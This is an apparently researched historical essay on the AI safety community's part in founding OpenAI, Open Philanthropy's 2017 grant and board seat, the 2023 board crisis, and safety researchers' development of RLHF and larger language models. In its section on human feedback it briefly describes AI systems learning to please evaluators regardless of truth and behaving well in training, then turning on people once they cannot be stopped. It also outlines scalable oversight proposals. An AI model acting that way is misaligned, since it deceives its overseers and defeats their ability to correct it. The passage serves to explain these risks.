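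After GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the possibility that Hoffman thought less likely is the one that matters. His argument there is sound if DeepMind would have kept its lead and used it to be careful. Both assumptions are doubtful, since other companies were investing too and Google might not have let Hassabis stop. Still, even an extra year or two with a single front-runner would have made any agreement to slow down easier to reach.

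Hoffman reported talking to many people in the community, some of whom tried to build the best case they could for OpenAI. He said he had not found one who would say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI "as conceived" was a good idea. This is evidence about his acquaintances in 2017 more than about the whole community. Hoffman's former housemate Christiano was working at OpenAI by then, as was Amodei.

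In a 2021 Twitter thread, during an argument about how much credit billionaires deserve, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He called everything else the people involved had achieved, which would include Musk's rockets and electric cars, a rounding error by comparison. He said there had been a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among people working on AI before the launch, and that Musk had wrecked it by turning the discussion into a contest over who would own the technology. In Yudkowsky's view, the problem was that nobody knew how to make the technology safe for any owner.

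A LessWrong commenter who broadly agreed with Yudkowsky suggested three ways OpenAI's founding might have done damage. Coordination is much harder with two leading laboratories than with one. OpenAI had also made secrecy disreputable, so a developer who later wanted to hold back dangerous results would face pressure to publish. Finally, its papers had drawn new competitors into the field. The commenter admitted that more laboratories would probably have appeared anyway, and that it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

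This last admission is awkward for Yudkowsky, who had helped DeepMind find its first big investor. He can answer that a single careful laboratory isn't in a race until a second one appears. But the spirit of cooperation he remembers is hard to check, and another commenter doubted that it could have lasted. The commenter wrote that humanity barely manages to cooperate over nuclear weapons, and that AI was cheaper to develop, moved faster and offered a bigger advantage to whoever stopped cooperating.

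### Why so few people objected

Later in 2021, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum used Yudkowsky's verdict to criticise the community. It argued that if OpenAI's launch was as harmful as he said, the harm from even a small contribution to making AI safety popular might outweigh all the good the movement had done. Alexander Berger, a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had recently mentioned the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that one of effective altruism's biggest effects was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger didn't endorse this view, but he said he had not seen the community grapple with it much.

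The author asked why nobody was alarmed, given that Amodei, Olah, Christiano and others had recently left OpenAI. The author suggested that people could at least stop recommending non-safety jobs there, or persuade Microsoft's employees to oppose the company's support for OpenAI. The author also asked whether people were silent because they trusted Open Philanthropy's seat on the board or because they didn't want to antagonise powerful people.

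The most informative answer came from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019. People with inside experience and a poor impression of the company felt constrained about speaking in public, he wrote, and many also had conflicts of interest. He said this applied to him. It follows that the lack of public complaints from former staff was weak evidence that they had none. (The author then emailed five former employees and offered them an anonymous form.)

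Others thought the complaint itself was the mistake. One commenter argued that because OpenAI was among the leading laboratories, its willingness to listen to the community was valuable, and a badly researched attack would put that at risk for very little gain. That may well be true of any single post, but if everyone avoids criticism to protect that willingness, a company can expect little public criticism from the people who understand it best.

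In 2023 Alexander gave a much angrier account than he had in 2015. In the early 2010s, he wrote, alignment people most wanted to avoid a race. Their plan was to let DeepMind work slowly and without hype. Then Musk founded OpenAI and "murdered that plan, mutilated the corpse, and danced on its grave". To estimate the damage, Alexander cited forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. That left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though he suspected the forecasters had overreacted.

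Alexander's readers questioned this account. One doubted that OpenAI had sped anything up by more than a year. Another asked who had been trying to avoid a race, arguing that Nvidia, the big technology companies and the universities certainly had not. The account is also hard to reconcile with Alexander's own 2015 essay, which described careless teams already rushing ahead when OpenAI appeared. Tallinn's recollection that Hassabis hoped to build up a lead and then pause suggests that there was something like a plan, but only a few dozen people shared this hope, and Google had never agreed to it.

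### The defenders

Jacob Hilton was a researcher at OpenAI when he published *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* in August 2022, after Altman had reviewed a draft. He conceded to critics that about 100 of OpenAI's researchers worked on capabilities and about 30 on alignment, and that most employees had not joined mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe. If forced to choose, he would probably have had OpenAI slow its capabilities work.

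But he insisted that its leaders understood the dangers of AI, including the danger of a race. In its charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. He thought the leaders disagreed with the community mainly about facts. They expected AI to improve more gradually, had more hope of solving alignment through experiments, and worried more about bad people getting hold of AGI. Someone with those beliefs can support OpenAI without being careless about extinction.

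Several safety researchers were unimpressed. In the discussion under Hilton's post, one pointed out that critics had accused OpenAI of making race dynamics worse, not of being unaware of them. The charter's promise applies late in the race, and OpenAI decides whether a competitor is careful enough to deserve its help. In March 2026 Hilton added a note saying he no longer held many of the opinions in the post and warning that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". His assurances about what the leaders cared about are therefore not very reliable, but his list of factual disagreements is still useful.

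Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then, gave a more mixed judgement in the same discussion. He thought the company had meaningfully sped up AI and had not thought enough about that harm. He also thought people on LessWrong greatly exaggerated the harm so far, and that OpenAI's other effects, good or bad, probably mattered more. He called the period when only DeepMind was working on AGI "relatively flimsy" and likely to end soon whatever Musk did. Christiano had been at the Menlo Park dinner and had worked at the company, so his opinion deserves more weight than most, though he had some reason to hope that his years there had done good.

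Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, defended OpenAI more warmly in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), although he put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%. He thought OpenAI had reduced the danger on balance by releasing useful but visibly flawed products, which gave the public something concrete to argue about. In his experience, the company had also done what it said it would do. He thought critics attacked it more than other companies because it published more for them to attack, and that if they kept punishing it for being open, other companies would learn to disclose less.

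Critch's point about incentives is a good reason to criticise OpenAI fairly, but it has little bearing on whether anyone should have founded it. The point about public awareness is more relevant. A commenter replied that some company's product would eventually have alarmed the public anyway, so OpenAI deserves little credit for the alarm. The same commenter ranked OpenAI at about the 90th percentile of the AGI companies that might have existed instead, citing its charter, its nonprofit control and its openness about its plans, but guessed that it had taken away three to seven years of preparation and considered that too great a loss. Another reader thought those years mattered less than they seem to, because alignment research done before there were large language models to study would mostly have been unproductive.

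Elsewhere on LessWrong, a writer who thought a race was inevitable called it "potentially a major win" for the rationalists that the leading laboratory had a plan as decent as OpenAI's. These defences compare OpenAI with other AGI companies that might have taken its place. In 2015, however, the most likely alternative was a stronger Google. Musk testified that he recruited Sutskever from Google while its founders repeatedly tried to keep him. Without OpenAI, Sutskever would probably have stayed. So to defend the founding, one has to argue that Google and DeepMind would have handled a longer lead badly. Musk and Altman believed this, but hardly anyone in the community has tried to show that they were right.

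### Musk's admission and the community's share

Musk now accepts part of the criticism. He told The Economist in July 2026 that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then spun out of it and become the leader, and that all this had "accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). He seemed resigned to it, saying that all roads lead to acceleration, so you can be sad about it or join the club.

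He had joined it some time before. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that xAI was by then part of SpaceX and releasing models in competition with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He therefore has an obvious interest in believing that nobody could have slowed things down. His admission is more credible than the fatalism that came with it, because the admission doesn't serve that interest.

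*Musk says he would have created something like OpenAI on his own* (2026) reports that he had testified at the trial that spring that he would have created a nonprofit, open-source foundation "with or without Sam Altman" or Brockman. He was saying only that he could have managed without those two colleagues. He didn't say that he would have done it without reading Bostrom or meeting people who feared AI, and he told the jury that the same fear was his motive. His testimony therefore doesn't show that the community made no difference.

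One LessWrong writer blamed OpenAI's founding on Musk's determination to act before talking to anyone. A reader corrected this by citing the guest list from Menlo Park. Musk and Altman had talked to people from the AI safety community, but they had not invited Yudkowsky or anyone else from MIRI, who would have been the most likely to object.

Musk and Altman also had little advice to defy when they founded OpenAI. Alexander's essay came out after the launch, Hoffman's more than a year later and Yudkowsky's thread more than five years later. *Superintelligence* does explain how a race tempts developers to neglect safety, so both men had access to the relevant warning. But the community had put far more effort into convincing powerful people that AGI would decide humanity's future than into telling them what to do once they believed it. Musk and Altman thought the technology was both decisive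 and unstoppable, and they set out to build it themselves, as ambitious people often do in that position.

The community's warnings probably helped to cause OpenAI's founding, because Musk would have been less likely to fund it if he had never come across them. Altman might have tried anyway, but he would have started later or on a smaller scale without Musk's money and help in hiring Sutskever. Members of the community may also have encouraged the plan, depending largely on what Amodei, Olah and Christiano told their hosts at dinner. If they urged caution, Musk and Altman overruled them, but if they were enthusiastic, they helped to plan a laboratory that the community's best-known writers later condemned.

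## Open Philanthropy's 30 million dollar grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, fifteen months after OpenAI's launch, Open Philanthropy promised the laboratory $30 million over three years. It was the funder's largest grant for AI risk so far, and most of OpenAI's researchers were working on making AI more capable. Defenders say the grant gave the AI safety community a vote on the board of a company that went on to lead the field. Critics say it achieved very little, and that the harm from boosting OpenAI's reputation and recruitment far outweighed the money spent.

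### The terms

Open Philanthropy explained the grant in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). OpenAI would receive $10 million a year to spend as it chose. Open Philanthropy got no shares, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the company's safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit the office about once a week and, among other things, argue for more alignment research.

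OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing this larger grant. It reasoned that very few companies were both trying to build transformative AI and hiring the best researchers, and that a funder worried about AI should build a close relationship with one of them. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. It also hoped that the connection would make safety research more respectable. Critics later complained that it had made OpenAI more respectable instead.

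Open Philanthropy recorded one past disagreement with OpenAI, which at its launch had stressed spreading AI as widely as possible. The funder thought this might reduce the danger or increase it, for instance if laboratories needed to keep some breakthroughs secret. It listed Scott Alexander's essay against openness as a source. But OpenAI had since said that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

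It did not discuss the other worry in Alexander's essay, that competition pushes developers to hurry, or consider whether $30 million might bring AGI closer. It said that supporting OpenAI would probably do good even without the partnership.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which laboratories mattered, and it did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had taken part in that judgement. In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky had named Amodei as one of the three advisers he talked to most about AI, all of them close friends. Their advice may have been good, since OpenAI did become as important as Karnofsky expected, but two of the people best placed to warn him against OpenAI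 worked there.

### How much money it was

OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its total costs. Its total costs were therefore about $32 million, and one year's payment from Open Philanthropy covered nearly a third of them. One commenter guessed that OpenAI had a budget of $9 million a year, which the grant would have more than doubled. The higher figure is more reliable because it comes from actual spending, although OpenAI was growing fast and was probably smaller when the two sides agreed on the grant.

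By 2019 the nonprofit had raised about $130 million of the $1 billion its founders had announced. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was about 23% of the amount raised. OpenAI has said that Musk, its best-known founder, gave less than $45 million, so Open Philanthropy gave more than two-thirds as much as he did.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of its grant to OpenAI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017), this was still a big increase on the $500,000 it had given MIRI in 2016, when it had strong reservations about MIRI's research.

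Open Philanthropy expected people to find the OpenAI grant surprisingly large. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only worked on reducing risk. It also disliked supplying too much of any organisation's budget, and OpenAI had other big donors. That rule is sensible for a funder, but it meant groups working only on safety could get less money partly because so few others would fund them.

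### Whether the money made OpenAI faster

OpenAI might have found the money elsewhere. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune Open Philanthropy was giving away, discussed this on the Effective Altruism Forum after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and set up its for-profit company sooner than 2019, though the other early donors might have given more instead. He hoped that the grant had slowed AI down, and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped anything up.

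Others in the discussion suspected that OpenAI gave up a board seat only because it badly needed the money. Moskovitz replied that young companies routinely give seats to their main backers. As he remembered it, Altman's invitation was friendly, and Altman wouldn't have resented Open Philanthropy for saying no.

One commenter compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract very large investments. If OpenAI had spent all its donations on draws, the $100 million it raised from everyone else would have given it a 63% chance of at least one such result, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million would have raised that chance to 73%. Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of the AI start-up Vicarious and had seen investors put in money because they liked the story and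 saw smaller signs of progress.

Moskovitz was defending a grant he had funded, but he is probably right that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. By late 2017 its leaders believed they would need billions of dollars a year, which no donor was offering, so they would have had to turn to investors anyway. The grant may have let them wait a little longer, which could have slowed OpenAI down or given its researchers time to produce better results to show investors.

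### The best grant or a foreseeable mistake

The argument grew after ChatGPT. In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (July 2023), Remmelt Ellen asked what would have happened without the community's early money for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the OpenAI grant was "quite likely the best grant that OpenPhil has made". He thought it had bought influence cheaply and had already led OpenAI to emphasise alignment more.

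Nick Laing, another forum member, objected that Greenblatt had left out the danger of speeding up the race. Laing wrote that the grant could have done more harm than good if it made the race even 0.001% faster. Greenblatt answered that he would happily accept a 0.001% speed-up if OpenAI became 5% more focused on alignment, though he thought the real speed-up was much larger. Laing conceded that this was a good argument. His instinct was that a speed-up of 0.1% would outweigh the 5%, but he was very unsure.

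If AGI was ten years away, 0.001% of that time is about 53 minutes and 0.1% is just under four days. Greenblatt thought the money was trivial compared with the work of the effective altruists who had taken jobs at OpenAI. He guessed that they had brought AGI forward by six months to three years. He didn't think the grant was responsible for most of them being there. But if it was responsible for even 1% of their effect, it brought AGI forward by two to eleven days, around the point where Laing thought the harm would exceed the benefit.

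The 5% was a guess too. OpenAI had just promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment over four years. One commenter took this as a sign that the grant had worked, but Will Aldred pointed out that the promise didn't cover computing power OpenAI secured later. If its total grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, as the computing power used for training had been, the promised amount would be less than a thousandth of what OpenAI had in 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the alignment work in May 2024.

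That year *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on LessWrong, argued that the grant had been a foreseeable mistake. Fowler wrote that OpenAI was putting capabilities ahead of safety, which was predictable because people and companies rarely turn down huge profits and power. He thought nobody involved in recommending the grant should make decisions about AI safety again.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, replied by quoting Open Philanthropy's explanation that it had wanted influence over OpenAI. Fowler therefore couldn't prove the grant was bad just by showing that OpenAI was. Greenblatt added that readers needed this context because Fowler seemed to be arguing that OpenAI was bad and therefore its funders were too. Open Philanthropy had funded Redwood, so neither man was disinterested. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had also expected general support for OpenAI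 to do good by itself, though it wouldn't have paid $30 million for that alone. Shlegeris's summary was therefore a little generous.

Fowler accepted that Open Philanthropy hadn't set out to speed up capabilities, and made his complaints more specific. He thought the funder got little say in how OpenAI was run, helped the company look safe, encouraged people to work there, and funded an organisation whose stated goal was AGI. He calculated that the same $30 million could have run an organisation the size of MIRI for about ten years at 2017 costs, or four at 2020 costs. He had also accused the funder of taking open-source AGI seriously, but backed down after rereading the passage on openness.

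Shlegeris insisted that Fowler had to show the grant was obviously bad when Open Philanthropy made it. Someone in the thread suggested checking whether anyone had said so at the time. Ben Hoffman had more or less said so soon after the grant, when he objected in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* to giving DeepMind a rival. Another participant said he had been arguing since 2018 that trying to influence the labs from inside would fail because of bad incentives and conflicts of interest.

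Open Philanthropy could therefore have heard the main objection in 2017. But Hoffman argued mostly that OpenAI should not exist, and by then it already did. Refusing the grant would not have made OpenAI disappear, whereas a director could at least try to change it. One commenter judged that the grant had probably done net harm but had seemed "great" in advance. "Defensible" would be fairer, because a funder that thought hard about the downside would have addressed racing.

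### Reputation, recruits and silence

A LessWrong writer later wrote that Altman gave Open Philanthropy a board seat in return for money and, more importantly, an endorsement. The endorsement helped OpenAI recruit effective altruists and made one of the few groups with the knowledge and standing to denounce the company less likely to do so. On this view, Altman deserves little credit for having had safety-minded people on his board.

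There is little evidence on whether the grant drew people to OpenAI. Fowler relied on what he had seen at conferences and on job boards. Amodei and Christiano already worked at OpenAI when the grant was announced, so it can't have led them to join. It may have reassured people who joined later, but nobody has asked enough of them to say how many. Greenblatt, who worried more about this effect than about the money, still guessed that having effective altruists inside OpenAI had been good overall.

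There is better evidence that people close to OpenAI kept quiet, though the grant was only one possible reason. When someone brought up in 2022 whether OpenAI made staff sign agreements not to criticise it, Karnofsky replied that he didn't know and that he hadn't signed one. Two years later reporters revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign such agreements or risk losing their shares. A critic in Fowler's thread complained that Karnofsky could have asked his contacts at the company. He was no longer a director in 2022, but he had been one for four years, and few outsiders could have got an answer more easily.

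Helen Toner, who joined OpenAI's board after the grant, apologised to the company in 2023 for mildly criticising it in an academic paper she had co-written. If a board member had to be that careful, employees and grant-funded researchers were unlikely to be bolder.

Confidentiality also hides the benefits. Moskovitz wasn't sure what he could legally share about Karnofsky's time on the board, and said only that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to think about them. A forum commenter remembered Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, saying that the seat had led to good changes she wasn't free to describe, but this account is second-hand and can't be checked. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask each year whether the partnership was making a concrete difference at OpenAI, and a published answer would have been better evidence than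 these recollections.

### The board seat in November 2023

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. The terms published in 2017 named only Karnofsky and gave the funder no right to choose a successor. Forum members who discussed this understood that Open Philanthropy had no formal seat after he left, though some people suspect that he recommended Toner.

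On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The forum post *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* identified two of the four remaining directors, Toner and Tasha McCauley, as having ties to effective altruism. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. In the discussion under *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle*, effective altruists argued over whether the two women's ties to the movement should be part of the story.

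Fowler took this as proof that the grant had gained Open Philanthropy little influence. He reasoned that if the directors couldn't remove the chief executive, they had never had much control. Shlegeris drew almost the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that prediction markets had shown a substantial chance of Altman staying gone, and argued that if he had, Fowler would hardly have called the board's influence underwhelming. Fowler partly conceded the point but replied that Open Philanthropy, with its close relationship to OpenAI, should have known more than the average bettor.

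People were unsure even at the time. On 18 November, a commenter in the thread under Ellen's question wrote that the original grant still looked like a good bet, but feared that Altman would either start a less careful laboratory or return and remove the safety-minded directors. Altman returned four days later, and those directors left the board.

Shlegeris is right that a gamble can be sensible and still fail, but the board seat was losing value long before the gamble. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no investors to please, so its directors could largely do as they liked. By 2023 its employees held valuable stakes in the for-profit company and Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, so the board could fire Altman but couldn't run OpenAI without people who wanted him back. Karnofsky was a director in 2019 when OpenAI created the for-profit company. Probably the most important unknown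 about the grant is whether he objected, or won any protections in exchange for agreeing.

One commenter in Fowler's thread thought $30 million still wasn't such a bad deal for a board seat at what became the leading AGI company. At the start of 2023, about half the board seemed to care about AI safety, and a year later none of the members did. The commenter thought the community's real mistake was putting so little effort into keeping its place.

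### What Open Philanthropy believed about AGI

In December 2025, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) invited readers to dispute Yudkowsky's view that Open Philanthropy had expected AGI too late and thought disaster too unlikely, and that these beliefs had determined its funding. He said that people kept asking him in private for a critique of effective altruism, and that he felt guilty about giving one without letting its targets reply. He cited a 2020 report by Cotra, which gave a median date about 30 years away, and one by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk at around 5%. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the risk had been able to direct substantial funding before ChatGPT, and said that evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerated internal debate wouldn't count.

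Some of the replies dealt with Oxford's effective altruists, whom Yudkowsky had also accused. In 2017 Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had asked well-known colleagues there for their median dates for AGI. The eight answers, including his own, ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's accusation about Oxford, but it doesn't show what Open Philanthropy thought. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, recalled that some of its close advisers expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

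People who knew the funder better replied on the LessWrong version of the post. One former grantee agreed it was fair to say that, around 2020, Open Philanthropy expected AGI in about 30 years and put the risk of ruin at about 10%. But he argued that these beliefs hardly affected its technical grants, because staff preferred to prepare for an early and dangerous AGI, where their work could make more difference. Shlegeris made a similar argument. The former grantee also recalled a staff member refusing to tell him their opinion on a question, so that grantees wouldn't change their opinions to match.

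Yudkowsky was unmoved, and said that asking researchers for papers "just in case" tends to produce papers that do harm, and that being earnest didn't excuse being wrong. Someone else who replied to him described a private talk in 2018 by people Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers took short timelines seriously but wouldn't say so publicly, because they feared people would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If this account is accurate, the public got a calmer picture than some of Open Philanthropy's advisers held privately.

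The OpenAI grant supports the funder's defenders on timelines. Five years before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy justified the grant's size by pointing to the possibility of transformative AI within 20 years, so a short timeline did direct a very large sum. It's an awkward example for everyone, because Yudkowsky wanted people to take short timelines seriously but thought OpenAI's launch was a catastrophe. The two sides disagreed about this grant mainly because they disagreed about how dangerous AGI would be. Someone who thinks AGI will probably kill everyone has little reason to help a laboratory build it in exchange for one vote on its board, while someone who puts the risk at 10% might reasonably hope that a good director could lower it to 8%.

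### Karnofsky in retrospect

Karnofsky defended the grant when Dwarkesh Patel asked about it in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world.

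He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's record. He said much of the money had gone towards "getting to be part of their early decision making", which he thought had been worth having. The transcript garbles his overall verdict, but he seems to have meant that it was one of Open Philanthropy's better grants. He gave no example of a decision he had changed. The interview took place before the board's failure in November 2023, so it doesn't show whether he still holds that view.

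A reply to Yudkowsky, apparently by Karnofsky, discusses his past beliefs about AGI but not the grant. He has not given up on inside influence, though the kind he has since defended doesn't require a seat on a competitor's board. By the summer of 2025 he was working at Anthropic, and in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* he argued that a leading AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that its competitors might copy, trying out policies that governments could later require, and gathering data on what advanced AI can do.

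## Safety researchers' work on human feedback and larger language models

While Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board, safety researchers at the company were developing the method that later turned language models into popular chatbots. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. Some of the researchers also pushed OpenAI, and then DeepMind, to build much larger models. They said both kinds of work would help with alignment, and both also made the companies' products far more valuable.

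Richard Ngo, a former researcher at both companies, made the fullest case against alignment researchers in an August 2026 essay from his series *What just happened?*. He argued that they had done so much to advance capabilities that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research had lost most of its meaning. Christiano, who led the early work on human feedback, guesses that his own contribution brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

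### How training on human feedback works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, so it needs a way to score what the system does. A game of chess is easy to score, but nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is. Most people can still read two answers and say which is better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those choices into a score.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI did this with GPT-3, using a team of 40 contractors. It took three steps:

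1. The contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. This is ordinary supervised training.
2. The contractors ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 requests, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. Nobody had to read the answers at this stage, so the model could get far more practice than the contractors could have marked.

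To get from choices to scores, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, borrowed a rule from statistics. If the reward model gives two answers the scores a and b, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Chess ratings predict the winner in much the same way. The researchers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

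The obvious weakness of human feedback is that the system learns to please the people judging it. If they can't tell whether a plausible answer is true, they will reward it anyway. A very capable system might also behave well during training and turn on people once they could no longer stop it. Christiano expected both problems from the beginning. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes his description of the method as a "basic solution", meant to make it easier to work on harder problems.

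The harder problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, was how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Around 2018 there were three main proposals. Christiano wanted to break hard questions into pieces that people could judge with the help of AI assistants. Geoffrey Irving wanted two AI systems to debate in front of a human judge, hoping that each would expose the other's mistakes. Jan Leike wanted to train AI systems to help people evaluate the next, stronger systems. All three required a system that could learn from expensive human judgements, and in 2017 most researchers doubted that this was practical.

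### From backflips to GPT-3

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", published in 2017, showed that a system could learn tasks from human judgments of its behavior. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and Jan Leike at DeepMind, and their co-authors included Dario Amodei and Shane Legg. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the one they preferred. They judged less than 1% of what the system did, and it learned most of the tasks with between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to score with a formula.

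Christiano and colleagues gave a safety reason for the work. A designer who writes a simple scoring rule may get a system that satisfies the rule without doing what the designer wanted. They linked this problem to the worries in Bostrom's book and in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. No product was yet in prospect. They also listed earlier researchers who had trained systems on people's comparisons since at least 2011. So henryaj exaggerates in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026) by writing that Christiano and Amodei "co-invented" RLHF, though they were the first to make it work on such complex tasks.

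Christiano wanted to try the method on language next. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls building a prototype in mid-2017 with Alec Radford, who later created the first GPT model, but it wasn't promising enough to scale up. Irving joined OpenAI around then and was even more convinced that language was the right thing to work on. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first project in 2019. The team had to build a lot of software for training and running language models while colleagues were developing GPT-2.

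The push to make the models bigger came mainly from Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI*, that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", according to her book. Irving told Sebastian Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine* that the team had struggled to get its models to obey instructions and then decided "let's just make the language models stronger".

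This was a sensible reason for a safety researcher to want a better model, since nobody can study how a system follows instructions if it can't understand them. But it justifies building ever larger models, because a larger one will always be better to study. When Microsoft was about to give OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, Amodei wanted to use all of them for GPT-3. According to a passage from Hao's book that henryaj quotes, many researchers doubted that it would work and some argued for smaller steps, but Amodei was adamant and other leaders backed him. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. GPT-3 came out in 2020 with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns), compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. OpenAI sold access to it, and other companies built it into hundreds of applications.

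Mallaby writes that Amodei, Irving and Christiano favoured scaling, which he calls "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". But in a footnote to his essay in *What just happened?*, Ngo reports that Christiano told him he did not support scaling up GPT-2. Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI, while Irving supported it. On this account, Christiano was responsible for the human feedback but only partly for the size of the models, although he counts "early language model training" among the things he helped with.

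Hao is as critical as Mallaby, but for a different reason. Amodei told her that OpenAI looked for systems that posed some of the difficulties of AGI, so that it would be ready for AGI itself. She points out that this makes sense only if AGI is coming whatever OpenAI does, and she thinks nobody else would have built such enormous models. Ngo thinks someone else would have, because computing power keeps getting cheaper.

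In January 2020 Amodei's group also published the scaling laws paper, which showed that a language model's errors fall at a predictable rate as developers add parameters, data and computing power. A company could now estimate how much better a larger model would be before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. henryaj argues that no one would have wanted to spend that much otherwise. This is probably too strong, since GPT-3's abilities would have impressed investors anyway.

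Ngo had originally used the paper as an example of Amodei being unwilling to hold anything back. One commenter replied that OpenAI had kept it unpublished for about six months, and another said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo said he had no inside information and had relied on the fact that Amodei led the team and was the paper's senior author. He withdrew the claim, though he suspected the source was being too kind to Amodei. He kept his view that the paper did a lot to persuade academics that AGI was plausible.

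### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

By early 2021 Irving, Amodei and Christiano had all left OpenAI. Christiano had taken over Irving's team and ended up running OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). Leike moved from DeepMind to replace Christiano.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was meanwhile leading WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could look things up on the internet. Ngo joined OpenAI that year and remembers Schulman arguing that models would be more honest if they could check their facts. This argument attracted several researchers who cared mainly about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, whose defence of OpenAI came out the next year. But a commenter on Ngo's essay, who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, recalled telling the people involved that the project was obviously not a good way to help.

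OpenAI's alignment team published InstructGPT, a project led by Leike and Ryan Lowe, in March 2022. Ouyang and colleagues argued that GPT-3 was misaligned because it had learned to predict the next word on a web page rather than to follow a person's instructions helpfully and safely. After the three steps of training, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that raters preferred to those of plain GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers put some examples in GPT-3's prompt to help it. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

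These improvements in alignment were also commercially useful to OpenAI, which was selling access to GPT-3. The researchers measured them on requests from OpenAI's customers, and a model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size is much cheaper to run.

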